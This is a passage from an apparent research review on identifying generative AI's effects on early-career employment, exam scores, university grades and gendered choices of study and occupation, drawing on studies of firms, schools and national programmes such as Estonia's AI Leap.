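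| Reversal of pandemic hiring | Software job postings peaked in early 2022 | A return to normal from an unusual peak looks like a collapse |
| Remote work | From 2020 | Work done on a computer is both easy to do from home and highly exposed to AI, and employers may avoid hiring beginners they can't train in person |
| US tax rules | From tax year 2022 | Companies had to spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years, which made developers more expensive |
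| Disrupted education | From 2020 | Graduates who missed teaching may be less prepared for jobs that require a degree, and those jobs tend to be highly exposed |

Suppose the hiring boom raised the number of young people employed in an exposed occupation from its usual 100 to 115 by the time of the launch, and the number was back to 100 three years later. If nothing changed in the unexposed occupations, the before-and-after comparison would show a fall of 13%, even if nobody had used AI.

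Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the boom was already over when ChatGPT appeared. In their data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom and were roughly complete by November 2022. The other 17 took exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic position, which a return to normal cannot explain.

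To account for interest rates, they use earlier estimates of how strongly each occupation reacts to monetary policy. Exposed occupations are less sensitive than others on average, and controlling for this sensitivity changes the estimated decline only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. But the sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may miss what happened to software companies in 2022. Tucker estimates that monetary policy explains up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment, which seems a reasonable compromise. The gap has also kept widening since interest rates peaked.

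In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compare young workers in more and less exposed occupations within the same company and month, which controls for anything that affects the whole company equally. The decline then becomes significant only in 2024, and they accept that other factors at least partly caused the earlier falls. In their August revision, they add that these within-company estimates are sensitive to how they process the data.

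AI could still be the cause of a change that began in 2024. Frank and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task AI models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Employers therefore had more reason to replace beginners in 2024 than when ChatGPT first appeared. If they began doing so only then, November 2022 is the wrong dividing line.

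Education is harder to account for. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated decline falls from 18 points to 9 and is significant only at the 10% level. They point out that AI may be good at what people learn in formal education, in which case the control removes part of the real effect. Graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed group, so the data contain few direct comparisons that could settle this.

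### Was it remote work?

*The broken ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) favours remote work as the explanation for reduced hiring of beginners, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the US, Britain, Canada and Australia. Fortune (2026) reports that juniors' share of new hires has fallen by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points in each of the four countries since 2019. When Lambert and Schindler test AI exposure and suitability for remote work separately, the junior share falls about 5 percentage points more in occupations two standard deviations higher on either measure. When they test both together, the remote-work effect remains and the AI effect shrinks sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero.

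Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied this method as closely as they could with their payroll data and still found an AI effect. They defined juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role, so the two studies cover slightly different groups. The conflict isn't surprising, because jobs that people can do from home are mostly jobs that AI can help with. With this much overlap, modest differences in the data can change which explanation appears to matter.

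David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that remote work turned routine office tasks into a form that AI could take over. If he is right, remote work is part of how AI affects jobs, and it would be a mistake to ask which of the two caused the decline.

Job postings show more directly what employers want, and their timing also counts against using the launch as the dividing line. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that postings for exposed occupations began to fall behind before 2022. The gap showed no clear further break after ChatGPT appeared, and it stabilised after 2023. Within exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior roles moved broadly in parallel.

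In *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026) reach a more mixed conclusion from 368 million job postings. They compare occupations within the same metropolitan area, industry and month, and find that postings in the most exposed quarter of occupations fell by about 8.6% after the launch. They attribute this fall to ChatGPT. Junior postings fell considerably more than senior ones, but this gap opened in 2021–22, did not change abruptly at the launch, and disappeared when they accounted for remote work. The two postings studies disagree about whether ChatGPT reduced total demand and whether juniors did worse than seniors, but neither finds that the launch made employers favor senior workers over junior ones.

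Unemployment has risen among young people without degrees too, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, although they are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. This suggests that AI isn't the cause of the general weakness, but it could still have made things worse for graduates.

### A later dividing line

A later release might work better as the dividing line if the trouble with November 2022 is that so much else was happening. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses the September 2025 launch of Claude Code 2.0, which greatly improved AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps using other software). The paper measures each listed American company's exposure by how its share price moved in weeks when the use of agents grew quickly. Before the release, exposure had no significant relation to growth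 in job postings. Over the following six months, postings grew 4.73% less for each additional standard deviation of exposure, and the difference appeared only in jobs below senior level.

The absence of an earlier divergence is an advantage over the ChatGPT studies. But postings were already lower in October 2025, when agents' share of AI use in the researchers' data had risen only from 8.5% to 10.3%. That is very fast for an effect of the tool itself. Companies may have been acting on expectations, or investors may have marked down companies that were about to hire less anyway. Borri and colleagues also found that the usual occupational exposure scores predicted postings poorly, which is a problem for studies that rely on them.

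### Fewer jobs do not necessarily mean more segregation

These studies are all about the number of jobs, and a large fall in jobs can leave segregation almost unchanged. Suppose that 65% of young women and 49% of young men work in exposed occupations, and that employment then falls 11% in those occupations and rises 10% in the others, for both women and men. The share in exposed occupations falls to about 60% for women and 44% for men, and D across the two groups of occupations rises from 0.160 to 0.163.

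Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and that employment has fallen more steeply for young women than for young men. But their payroll data may not represent women's jobs well. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in the payroll data and 2.2 points in a large national survey. The discrepancy is concentrated in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs did 7.4 points worse in the payroll data and 24.5 points better in the survey. Changes to the survey's population weights may explain part of this. Women hold most of the jobs in education and health, so the choice of data could reverse a study's conclusion about women.

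### How have students responded?

Students' choices of subject could change who enters an occupation long before the change appears in employment figures. Counts of degrees awarded also respond slowly, because Americans who graduated in 2023 had chosen their subjects before ChatGPT existed. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, therefore use enrolment. They give each of 39 groups of degrees the average exposure score of the jobs its young graduates held between 2009 and 2019. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) build a similar score to track what happens to students after graduation.

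Enrolment in the fifth of degrees most exposed to AI was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017. Computer science, one of the most exposed, lost 8% of its students between 2024 and 2025, but engineering and business are also highly exposed and both grew. Whether AI seems to be driving students away therefore depends on whether a researcher looks only at computer science or at all exposed degrees. Across all degrees, the more exposed ones tended to grow less between 2024 and 2025, but the relationship was not quite statistically significant.

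Surveys suggest much more anxiety about AI than enrolment data do. *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors*, from Poets&Quants for Undergrads, reports that 47% of the 3,801 American students in a Gallup and Lumina Foundation survey had thought a great deal or a fair amount about changing their major because of AI. The figure was 60% for men and 38% for women, and 70% for technology students and 34% for those in health care. Yet a quarter of technology students said they had already changed their major because of AI, so some of the movement was probably into technology or between subjects within it. The survey can't show whether women's share of any subject rose or fell.

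In a Swiss experiment reported in *Generative AI and Career Choices*, Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026) asked over 7,000 adolescents aged about 15 to make three choices, each between two hypothetical training programmes. The occupations these led to differed in salary, opportunities for further training, the risk that technology would replace the occupation within five years, and the share of daily tasks done with generative AI. Because the last two varied separately, the researchers could distinguish two reasons for avoiding AI-heavy work: dislike of working with AI and fear of losing the job to it.

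On the whole, the adolescents disliked working with AI, and girls disliked it more than boys. They accepted more of it if the total amount stayed moderate and the risk of automation didn't rise. When an occupation already involved a lot of AI, any further increase put them off strongly, especially the girls. Offering further training made both sexes more willing to accept it. Gschwendt and colleagues say they didn't aim to predict real choices, but Swiss pupils make a binding decision at about this age, so the question was familiar. They also cite an earlier study by Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, which found that Swiss students searched less for exposed occupations after ChatGPT's launch.

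### News about jobs or advice from a chatbot?

Girls and boys in the Swiss experiment responded differently to the same occupations, even though no chatbot advised them. If girls turned away from computing because it involves a lot of AI, women's share of applicants would fall, just as it would if chatbots steered them towards nursing. If men turned away at a higher rate than women, as in the earlier example of a computing course, women's share would rise, which could hide an effect of stereotyped advice.

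News is the more likely cause of most changes in enrolment so far. Eckhardt and Goldschlag cite several pre-ChatGPT studies showing that students respond to the job market in their field. Within weeks of the launch, the press published warnings that AI would destroy white-collar jobs, so even a sudden break in applications in early 2023 could have come from people who had never used the chatbot. Exposure scores can't show whether the chatbot's advice caused a change, because they measure which tasks AI can do, not which occupations it recommends to whom.

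A researcher studying the effect of ChatGPT's advice would need a different score. They could ask early versions of ChatGPT to recommend degrees to women and men with otherwise identical profiles, and record how much more often it recommended each subject to one gender than the other. They could then compare subjects with similar AI exposure, such as engineering and business, and test whether the gender gap in applications widened more in subjects where the recommendations differed more by gender. News about AI and jobs should affect similarly exposed subjects more equally than stereotyped advice would.

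This would remove much of the confounding from job prospects, but parallel trends would still be doubtful. The subjects with the most skewed recommendations are probably those that already had the largest gender gaps, and efforts such as campaigns to recruit women into engineering were changing those gaps before ChatGPT. Researchers would also need access to the old models to test them. Few applicants can have asked ChatGPT about degrees in its first months, so any effect of its advice would have built up over several years of applications, with no sharp break at the launch to distinguish it from other changes.

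## What can be learned from schools and universities that adopt or forbid AI?

Schools and universities give researchers many separate places to compare, which bans and launches mostly did not. A country can have thousands of schools, a new policy usually has a date, and education records often link pupils to the courses they take later. So far, researchers have used such records to study AI's effect on grades and exams, not on what people go on to study. But exams also affect who enters which occupation, because they decide who can enter many degrees.

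### Institutions choose their own policies

The main threat to any such comparison is that an institution's reasons for its AI policy may also affect which occupations its students enter. Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between schools, such as a long tradition of sending girls into engineering, but not changes that happen at the same time as the AI policy. Suppose a new head teacher buys AI licences and also starts a coding club for girls, and the club raises women's share of computing applicants by 2 points. In a comparison with other schools, those 2 points would look like an effect of AI. Bans have the same problem, since a school may forbid AI because cheating has got worse or its results are falling.

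Some institutions have no single AI policy to study. According to *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), Middlebury, an American liberal arts college, has no college-wide AI policy, so the rules may differ from course to course.

A tiny effect also remains hard to detect with many schools. With 200 applicants per school and the clustering correction used earlier, detecting the 0.2-point effect would take nearly 15,000 schools in each group, even if a lottery decided which ones got AI.

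### Chinese pupils who began using AI at different times

The largest study of school pupils, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), compares individual pupils rather than schools. It uses records for 26,811 secondary pupils in one county in central China. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked them when they had first used generative AI, and about 80% had used it by then. The researchers compared changes in the scores of pupils who started in a given month with changes among pupils who had never used it, which avoids the bias that can arise when pupils start at different times.

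| Outcome | Full effect on pupils who adopted AI | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | About six months |
| Time per homework assignment | From 64 to 45 minutes | About six months |
| Monthly closed-book exams | −20% | About six months |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% | Two years |
| College entrance exam | −18% | Two years |

The percentages are relative to the average score of pupils not using AI. Strömberg and colleagues think the entrance-exam losses grew more slowly because these exams cover several years of material, most of which recent adopters had learned without AI.

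Most of the loss was among pupils who seem to have let AI do their homework. After more than five months of use, 81% of AI users were finishing assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than the quickest pupils without AI. Users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time.

### Why self-chosen adoption weakens the design

The pupils decided for themselves when to start using AI. Exam scores of adopters and non-adopters moved together until the month of adoption, which rules out a slow decline that began earlier but not a sudden one. A pupil who loses interest in school might start using AI and stop studying in the same month.

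Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who didn't use AI had a drop of more than 20%, even though the data include 2022 and 2023, when almost no pupils used AI. Ordinary setbacks are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. However, the researchers can't check earlier trends for the entrance exams, because each pupil takes these exams only once or twice.

The reported starting dates are a bigger worry. The full entrance-exam losses come from pupils who adopted AI at least two years before the June 2025 exams, so by June 2023. But ChatGPT was blocked in mainland China, and neither Ernie Bot nor Doubao, two of the tools these pupils used most, opened to the general public before August 2023. Some pupils accessed ChatGPT through VPNs, but it would be surprising if pupils in a fairly poor county relied on AI for homework that early. The monthly exams raise the same doubt,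 because pupils who said they started in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, had lost about a quarter of their scores by early 2023.

The pattern across subjects is also odd. The losses were largest in social sciences, at 27% on average, yet no more than 40% of pupils, or at most half of the AI users, reported using AI for subjects other than mathematics and English. If the harm came only from using AI in the subject itself, those pupils' scores would have had to fall by more than half.

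The evidence for the direction of the effect is better, at least for some uses. Strömberg and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Bastani and others, in which about 1,000 Turkish high-school students practised mathematics. Those whose AI tool gave direct answers then scored 17% lower in a closed-book exam. But other uses seem to help. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) randomised whether college students could use AI while studying, and found that access raised test scores by more than 0.2 standard deviations, although the gain later faded.

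*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) found no meaningful effect in the US. Using data from 2023 and 2024, it compared regions where ChatGPT activity dropped sharply in the summer holidays, a sign of heavy use for schoolwork, with regions where the drop was smaller. Regional averages can hide losses among heavy users. Even in the Chinese county, Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the overall average by only 3.4% by June 2024, because most pupils had not yet adopted it. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest, but we should still treat a 20% loss with caution.

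### Exams can change sorting without any career advice

In China, the high-school entrance exam sorts pupils into vocational schools and academic schools of different quality, and the college entrance exam alone determines college admission. If AI lowers some pupils' scores more than others', it changes who can enter which field, even if nobody asks it for career advice.

Boys lost more than girls in the monthly exams, 21.6% compared with 18.4%, and the gap in the entrance exams was similar. Strömberg and colleagues attribute most of the difference to boys spending more hours a week using AI.

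A gap of this size could greatly change women's share of admissions to selective degrees. Suppose girls' and boys' scores start with the same bell-shaped distribution, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a degree admits the top tenth. If AI lowers boys' average by 3 points more than girls', women's share rises from 50% to about 59%. If the true gap were only a tenth as large, their share would still rise by almost 1 point. That isn't directly comparable with the 0.2-point effect on stereotypical choices, but it suggests that changes in exam scores could easily hide an effect of advice.

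If the selective degree were engineering, a researcher might wrongly conclude that AI had encouraged women to become engineers. Comparing women and men with equal exam scores wouldn't solve the problem, because AI has affected the scores. A boy who scores 100 after AI lowered his score by 20 points is a different kind of applicant from a boy who scores 100 without AI.

Researchers would do better to study choices that pupils make before they know their results. British pupils, for example, apply to university before taking their final exams. These applications don't fully avoid the problem, since teachers predict each pupil's grades and the pupils know roughly how they are doing.

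### Did AI raise university grades?

Studies of universities usually compare courses. *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) covers about 37,000 students at an Israeli university from 2018 to 2024. The researchers call a course AI-compatible if at least 40% of its grade comes from work such as essays and take-home exams, and incompatible if at most 10% does. Most students take both kinds, so the researchers can compare each student's grades across courses before and after ChatGPT's launch.

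Grades in AI-compatible courses rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 relative to other courses, and the chance of failing fell by 30%. Women and men gained about equally. These are intention-to-treat effects, meaning they average over all students, including those who did not use AI. Hausman and colleagues estimate an effect of 3.5 points on students who used AI in the first year, which implies that a little over a quarter of students were using it.

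The second-year result is fragile. It falls from 1.3 points to 0.5 and loses statistical significance when the researchers match each AI-compatible course with a similar incompatible one. Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, also object that a course can switch groups between years. If a generous marker replaces an exam with an essay in 2023, average grades in the AI-compatible group can rise without any student using AI.

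Their own study avoids this by fixing each course's susceptibility to AI at its 2019 level. It covers 138,386 students at a large public university in the American Midwest, and it accounts for the pandemic, which moved courses online and probably made marking more lenient. They write the effect of AI as

$$\text{effect} = \beta_1 - \lambda\beta_2$$

where β₁ is how much grades in susceptible courses have changed since before the pandemic, relative to other courses, and β₂ is how much they had changed during it. The unknown λ is the share of the pandemic's effect that persisted after 2022. With made-up values of 0.01 for β₁ and −0.04 for β₂, the effect is 0.01 grade points if the pandemic's influence ended completely (λ = 0) and 0.05 if all of it remained (λ = 1).

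With the real data, the effect is indistinguishable from zero in the first case and small but positive in the second. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues can rule out an average effect above 0.11 points on the 4-point scale. A study of university applications would need a similar range, since the pandemic probably also affected what people applied for.

Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, is more confident that AI raised grades. At a public university in Texas, grades in courses made up entirely of writing and coding tasks rose by 0.12 points on the same scale relative to courses with none, and the share of A grades rose by about 13 percentage points. The 0.12-point rise is barely above the limit that Zumel Dumlao and colleagues set, so the two studies differ more on whether the effect is important than on its size.

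Grades can affect who enters which occupation because students often choose a main subject they do well in. If AI raises marks for essays but not for laboratory work, it could draw students away from laboratory sciences. An average rise of one point in a hundred would probably change few students' choices, and Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found no reliable change in students' reported interest in the subjects they took.

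Hausman and colleagues found that students who had AI during their introductory courses scored 0.9 points higher in later AI-compatible courses and 0.5 points lower in later incompatible ones. They interpret this as a trade-off between skill with AI and basic knowledge, but the 0.5-point drop is not statistically significant.

Hausman and colleagues are now linking their data to tax records, which could eventually show where graduates work. But their design compares the same student's grades across courses, and it will not carry over directly to occupations because a student usually ends up with one main occupation. The researchers would instead have to compare students who took many AI-compatible courses with students who took few, and those students probably wanted different jobs to begin with.

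### Women respond more strongly to a ban

A school's AI policy may change women's and men's access by different amounts. Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, surveyed 595 students at a Norwegian business school and randomly asked them to imagine a course that either allowed or forbade AI. These are the shares who intended to use it:

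| | AI allowed | AI forbidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 82.8% | 45.6% | −37 points |
| Men | 87.3% | 66.7% | −21 points |

The gap between men and women was less than 5 points when the course allowed AI and 21 points when it didn't. Women with high admission grades responded most strongly, while men mostly intended to use AI either way.

A ban could therefore affect sorting even if AI had the same effect on every user. Suppose that using AI raises anyone's chance of applying for a data science degree by 2 percentage points, and that 10% of both women and men apply while AI is allowed. If people acted on these intentions, a ban would lower these rates to about 9.3% for women and 9.6% for men. If there were equal numbers of women and men to begin with, women's share of applicants would fall from 50% to about 49%. Studies of school bans should therefore measure the change in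 AI use separately for women and men.

Carvajal and colleagues had 1,143 Norwegian managers rate invented job candidates. The managers rated women with top grades 7.6% higher if the women had generative AI skills, but gave men no such premium. A ban that stops more women than men from learning to use AI could therefore hurt women's job prospects.

Survey intentions are only a rough guide to behaviour under a real ban, and these students used AI more than most Norwegian students. In the American survey reported in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, students rated their likelihood of using AI 39 points lower under a ban than with unrestricted use, but every student answered for every policy, which may have exaggerated the difference. Both surveys asked about coursework, and a student who obeys a ban on AI-written essays can still ask a chatbot which career to choose.

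### The school bans of 2023

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023 and dropped the ban in May. Several Australian states, including New South Wales and Queensland, blocked it in state schools that year, while South Australia did not. No study appears to have used these bans to measure an effect on exams, applications or enrolment.

New York's ban was badly timed for studying college applications, because it began after many deadlines had passed and ended before the next year's applicants applied. The Australian bans are more promising, because the school year runs from January to December and final-year pupils apply during the second half. A researcher could compare state schools in New South Wales with those in South Australia, or with private schools in New South Wales that allowed ChatGPT. But Australia has only six states, so if state-wide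 changes dominate, the comparison has the same weakness as Italy's ban.

Home use is the more serious obstacle to learning from school bans. *Generative AI Usage and Exam Performance* (2024) notes that some institutions blocked ChatGPT only on school devices and networks, which leaves pupils free to use it on their own phones and at home. Home is also where they are likely to think about careers. We don't know how many pupils used ChatGPT outside these restrictions in 2023, but the bans probably did more to move their requests for advice out of school than to prevent them.

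A new ban of this kind would be even less useful, because few students would be new to generative AI. College Board's *High School Student Use of AI Is Surging* reports that 84% of American high-school students were using it for schoolwork by the end of the school year surveyed.

Providing AI doesn't guarantee a large change in use either. In *The GPT Surprise* (2024), researchers randomly offered GPT-4 to students in a very large online coding class, and only 14.2% of those offered it used it. If the offer affects only the students who use GPT-4 because of it, its average effect across everyone offered is about a seventh of its effect on those users.

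### Estonia gave AI to nearly everyone

Estonia's national AI Leap programme provides schools with AI tools and trains teachers to use them. Pupils get an app based on ChatGPT rather than the ordinary version. The app asks questions and tries to guide them to an answer. For example, a pupil who requests an essay on Greek gods first has to explain what the essay is for.

The original plan, described in Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), was to give pupils access on 1 September 2025. Apolitical's *AI Leap* explains that schools lacked a legal basis for using AI in lessons until parliament changed the law in December, so pupils had to wait until late January 2026. Access then spread by grade and type of school:

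| Group | Access to the pupils' app |
|---|---|
| Around 900 test users | Between October and December 2025 |
| Grades 10 and 11 in all 154 upper secondary schools, about 20,000 pupils | Late January 2026 |
| New grade 10, about 10,000 pupils | From autumn 2026 |
| Vocational schools, about 28,000 pupils | From autumn 2026 |

The figures for the 2026 expansion come from AI Leap's *For whom and when*. Eurydice reported in November 2026 that the programme was expanding across general and vocational education.

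Giving nearly all pupils the app is fair to them, but it leaves researchers with poor comparison groups. Pupils in grade 12 in 2025/26 left school without the app, while those a year below had it for more than a year before finishing in 2027. Comparing what the two year groups apply for would be a simple before-and-after study of one country, and anything else that changed between 2026 and 2027 would affect the result.

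Vocational pupils could serve as a comparison group only from January to autumn 2026, and many have already chosen an occupation. Their schools were also changing for other reasons. Eurydice's *National reforms in vocational education and training* (2025) describes new vocational curricula from 2025/26, alongside an extension of compulsory education to age 18.

Pupils choose whether to use the app, so comparing users with non-users would bring back the problem of self-chosen adoption. By March 2026, 7,700 pupils had activated an account, under 40% of those eligible, and just under half of these used it each week. Many of the others were probably using AI anyway, since Apolitical reports that between 64% and 90% of Estonian students already used commercial tools for schoolwork. For those students, the programme offers a different kind of AI. It is therefore closer to a change of content than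 Italy's ban was, but the app also changes how pupils do their homework, so it could affect their exam results as well as their career plans.

The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a large randomised trial as part of the programme, with results due later in 2026. The trial combines pupils' chat logs with standardised tests and measures of motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation. Apolitical does not list field of study among the outcomes. Adding it would be valuable, because researchers could use the logs to see who asked about careers and what the app replied, and admissions records to see what those pupils applied for.

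### A trial that an education ministry could run

A ministry that plans to provide AI to every school could choose the order by lottery. Half of the schools would get the tool in the first year, and the rest would get it after their final-year pupils had submitted university applications. Comparing the two groups' applications would give an unbiased estimate of the effect of providing the tool, because no school would have chosen its own date. Pupils in the waiting schools would still use commercial chatbots, so the ministry would have to survey AI use in both groups.

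This would still be an access effect, including any change in homework and exam results. To isolate the content effect, the ministry would need a second lottery among schools that have the tool. All of them would get the same help with schoolwork, but the lottery would decide which of two versions they used for careers questions. One would answer as the underlying model normally does. The other would be instructed to base its suggestions on interests and skills, and researchers would check that it gave girls and boys with the same profile the same options. No pupil would get deliberately biased advice. The RWI trial already varies what a chatbot tells individual students in a similar way, though not how the advice differs between women and men.

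The researchers should register their outcomes before any pupil uses the tool. The main outcome could be the share of pupils applying to a field in which their own gender is the majority, based on a list of fields fixed in advance. Without registration, the researchers could test many fields and report only the significant results. They should report exam scores separately, to show whether the tool also changed who qualified for which degree.

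Researchers would also need a record of the career advice the tool gives pupils. They could send it the same set of invented pupil profiles, identical except for gender, every month and whenever the provider changes the model, and save the recommendations. With suitable consent, anonymised logs could show how many real pupils asked about careers and whether they mentioned their gender. If the two versions of the tool gave nearly the same advice, a null result could not show whether biased advice matters.

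The trial would work best if every pupil had a careers conversation with the tool in class. Suppose the ordinary version leans 6 points further towards stereotypical fields than the other, and a third of pupils follow the advice, as in the earlier example. The effect is then 2 points instead of 0.2, because the trial no longer depends on the minority who would have asked anyway. With 65 pupils per school, about the size of an Estonian year group, and the same clustering correction as before, the researchers would need about 16,000 pupils, or roughly 250 schools, in each group. That is far more schools than Estonia has, but feasible in a larger country.

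## What can be learned from employers that adopt AI at different times?

Employers use AI in two ways that could affect who enters an occupation. They use it to do work, such as writing code or answering customers, which can change how many people they hire. They also use it in recruitment, to write job adverts and to interview or rank applicants, which can change whom they hire. Studies of AI that does the work have reached different conclusions about whether adopting firms hire fewer beginners. AI in recruitment is closer to the feedback loop, and field experiments have found that it can change the mix of women and men, sometimes just by changing who completes an application.

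### Firms that advertise for AI specialists employ fewer juniors

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses LinkedIn profiles to track employment at American firms. The October 2025 version covered nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, and the May 2026 version covers 65 million at 281,111. A firm counts as an adopter if it has ever advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. A language model found 131,845 such adverts, posted by 10,433 firms, among almost 200 million.

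Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters and was down about 9% relative to other firms after six quarters (7.7% in the October version), while senior employment kept growing. Most of the drop came from reduced hiring, and the drop was larger in occupations with high exposure scores.

As with schools, the main worry is that adoption may coincide with other changes. A company that wants to cut costs might close its graduate scheme and advertise for an AI engineer as part of the same plan. Adopters are also larger, with about 546 employees on average against 108 at other firms, and half of the adopters are in information or professional services. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore compare juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, and allow for industry trends that affect the two groups differently. This removes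 the effects of changes that affect the whole firm equally, but not the effects of a reorganisation aimed at juniors.

The timing is also a problem, because junior employment began to fall when only about one adopter in twenty had posted an integrator advert. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month posted their first. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring early because they expected AI to automate junior work. But in their analysis by time since each firm's first advert, junior employment is flat before the advert and falls by 8% over the next two years. This doesn't fit well with the 9% average fall across all adopters by mid-2024. More than a third of adopters had yet to post an advert by then, so the average could not have reached 9% if the fall began only after a firm's first advert.

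In the October version, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment was already falling before the first advert, except when they left out the information sector. That earlier decline disappeared in the later version, perhaps because the later version uses updated LinkedIn profiles. Either way, the date of the advert is an unreliable measure of when a firm changed its hiring.

Adopters also employ too few people to explain the national employment shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found to be 19%. Adopters account for 16% of employment in the data, so a 9% fall in their junior jobs would lower junior employment overall by at most about 1.4%. The two studies define their groups differently, but the gap between 1.4% and 19% is so large that most of the shortfall must come from firms that never advertised for an integrator, or from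 causes other than AI.

### Danish workplaces show no such difference

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danes in 11 highly exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. Their main measure of an employer's adoption is whether its workers say it encourages them to use chatbots. About 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use, and only 6% prohibited it.

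Early-career employment has fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbots than at others. The estimates rule out an effect of more than a third of a percentage point on young workers' share of jobs at these workplaces. Even if the effect were that large at every workplace that encourages chatbots, the national share would fall by only 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points. The actual fall was about 0.6 points, so differences between these workplaces and others explain at most a quarter of it.

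Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but the gap existed before ChatGPT. The survey data rule out an average effect of more than 2% on users' earnings after two years. Users who reported saving more than an hour a day had no measurable earnings gain either.

Like the comparisons between occupations, a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss a change that affected both groups equally. For example, firms without chatbots might also have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to improve. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this problem but argue that non-adopters are unlikely to have been affected if adopters show no change. Their argument doesn't cover employers who acted on expectations about AI.

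### Can both results be right?

The two studies may be measuring different things. A firm that advertises for an AI specialist has probably decided to rebuild part of its work around AI, while a firm that encourages its workers to use chatbots may have changed little else.

Young workers hold about 8% of jobs in the Danish data. If their employment fell by 9% at every workplace that encouraged chatbot use, as junior employment did at the American adopters, their share of jobs would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, twice the largest fall consistent with the estimates. But if it fell by that much at only a third of these workplaces, the average fall would be less than 0.25 points, and the study could easily miss it. However, Humlum and Vestergaard also found no detectable effect where employers combined encouragement with training and their own chatbot, which counts against this explanation.

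A third approach looks at what firms pay for. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. Firms that relied most on online freelancers in spring 2022 later cut the freelance share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than those that relied on them least, and increased the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic by 0.8 percentage points more. However, a firm that spent unusually large amounts on freelancers in one quarter will often spend less once the project ends, with or without AI. Stevens also notes that the most reliant firms' spending may already have been changing before ChatGPT was released.

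| | Sign of adoption | What it could miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | An advert for an AI integrator | Staff who use chatbots on their own, AI bought as ordinary software, and the date when use began |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers say their employer encourages chatbots | How deeply AI has changed the work, and when the policy began |
| Stevens | Payments to OpenAI or Anthropic | Tools from Google, Microsoft or Meta, and free accounts |

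None of these measures shows whether an employer used AI to choose between applicants, so any effect they reveal on who enters an occupation would come mainly from changes in the number of jobs.

### Chatbot users changed occupation more often

The Danish study also found that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have recently moved into their latest occupation. As a result, by December 2024 their working time in that occupation had risen since before ChatGPT by about 4% of a full-time job more than non-users' had. The link between chatbot use and switching was strongest in IT support and absent in teaching and accountancy, which require years of education. On average, users who switched moved into better-paid occupations.

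This could mean that chatbots help people do unfamiliar jobs, or that people in unfamiliar jobs start using chatbots. The survey did not record when each person began using one. Movement was no greater at workplaces that encourage chatbots, but we can learn little from that, because for anyone who changed employer, the encouragement came from the new employer.

A better test looks only at people who were already at their workplace before ChatGPT was released. Humlum and Vestergaard found that those whose employer later encouraged chatbots did not change occupation more than others. It therefore seems at least as likely that newcomers to an occupation adopt chatbots as that chatbots cause people to move. Repeating the test separately for women and men would show whether employers' policies affect how they sort into occupations.

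### When is the timing closer to random?

Employer encouragement is a better source of variation than workers' own choices when it changes use a lot and has little to do with the workers. The Danish data seem to meet both conditions. The share of workers who had ever used a chatbot at work was 41% where employers did nothing and 76% where they only encouraged it. Firm characteristics such as age and productivity explained just 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within occupations, but these characteristics don't include managers' hiring plans. The most convincing evidence would come from a policy that a parent company imposes on all its subsidiaries for reasons unrelated to any one of them.

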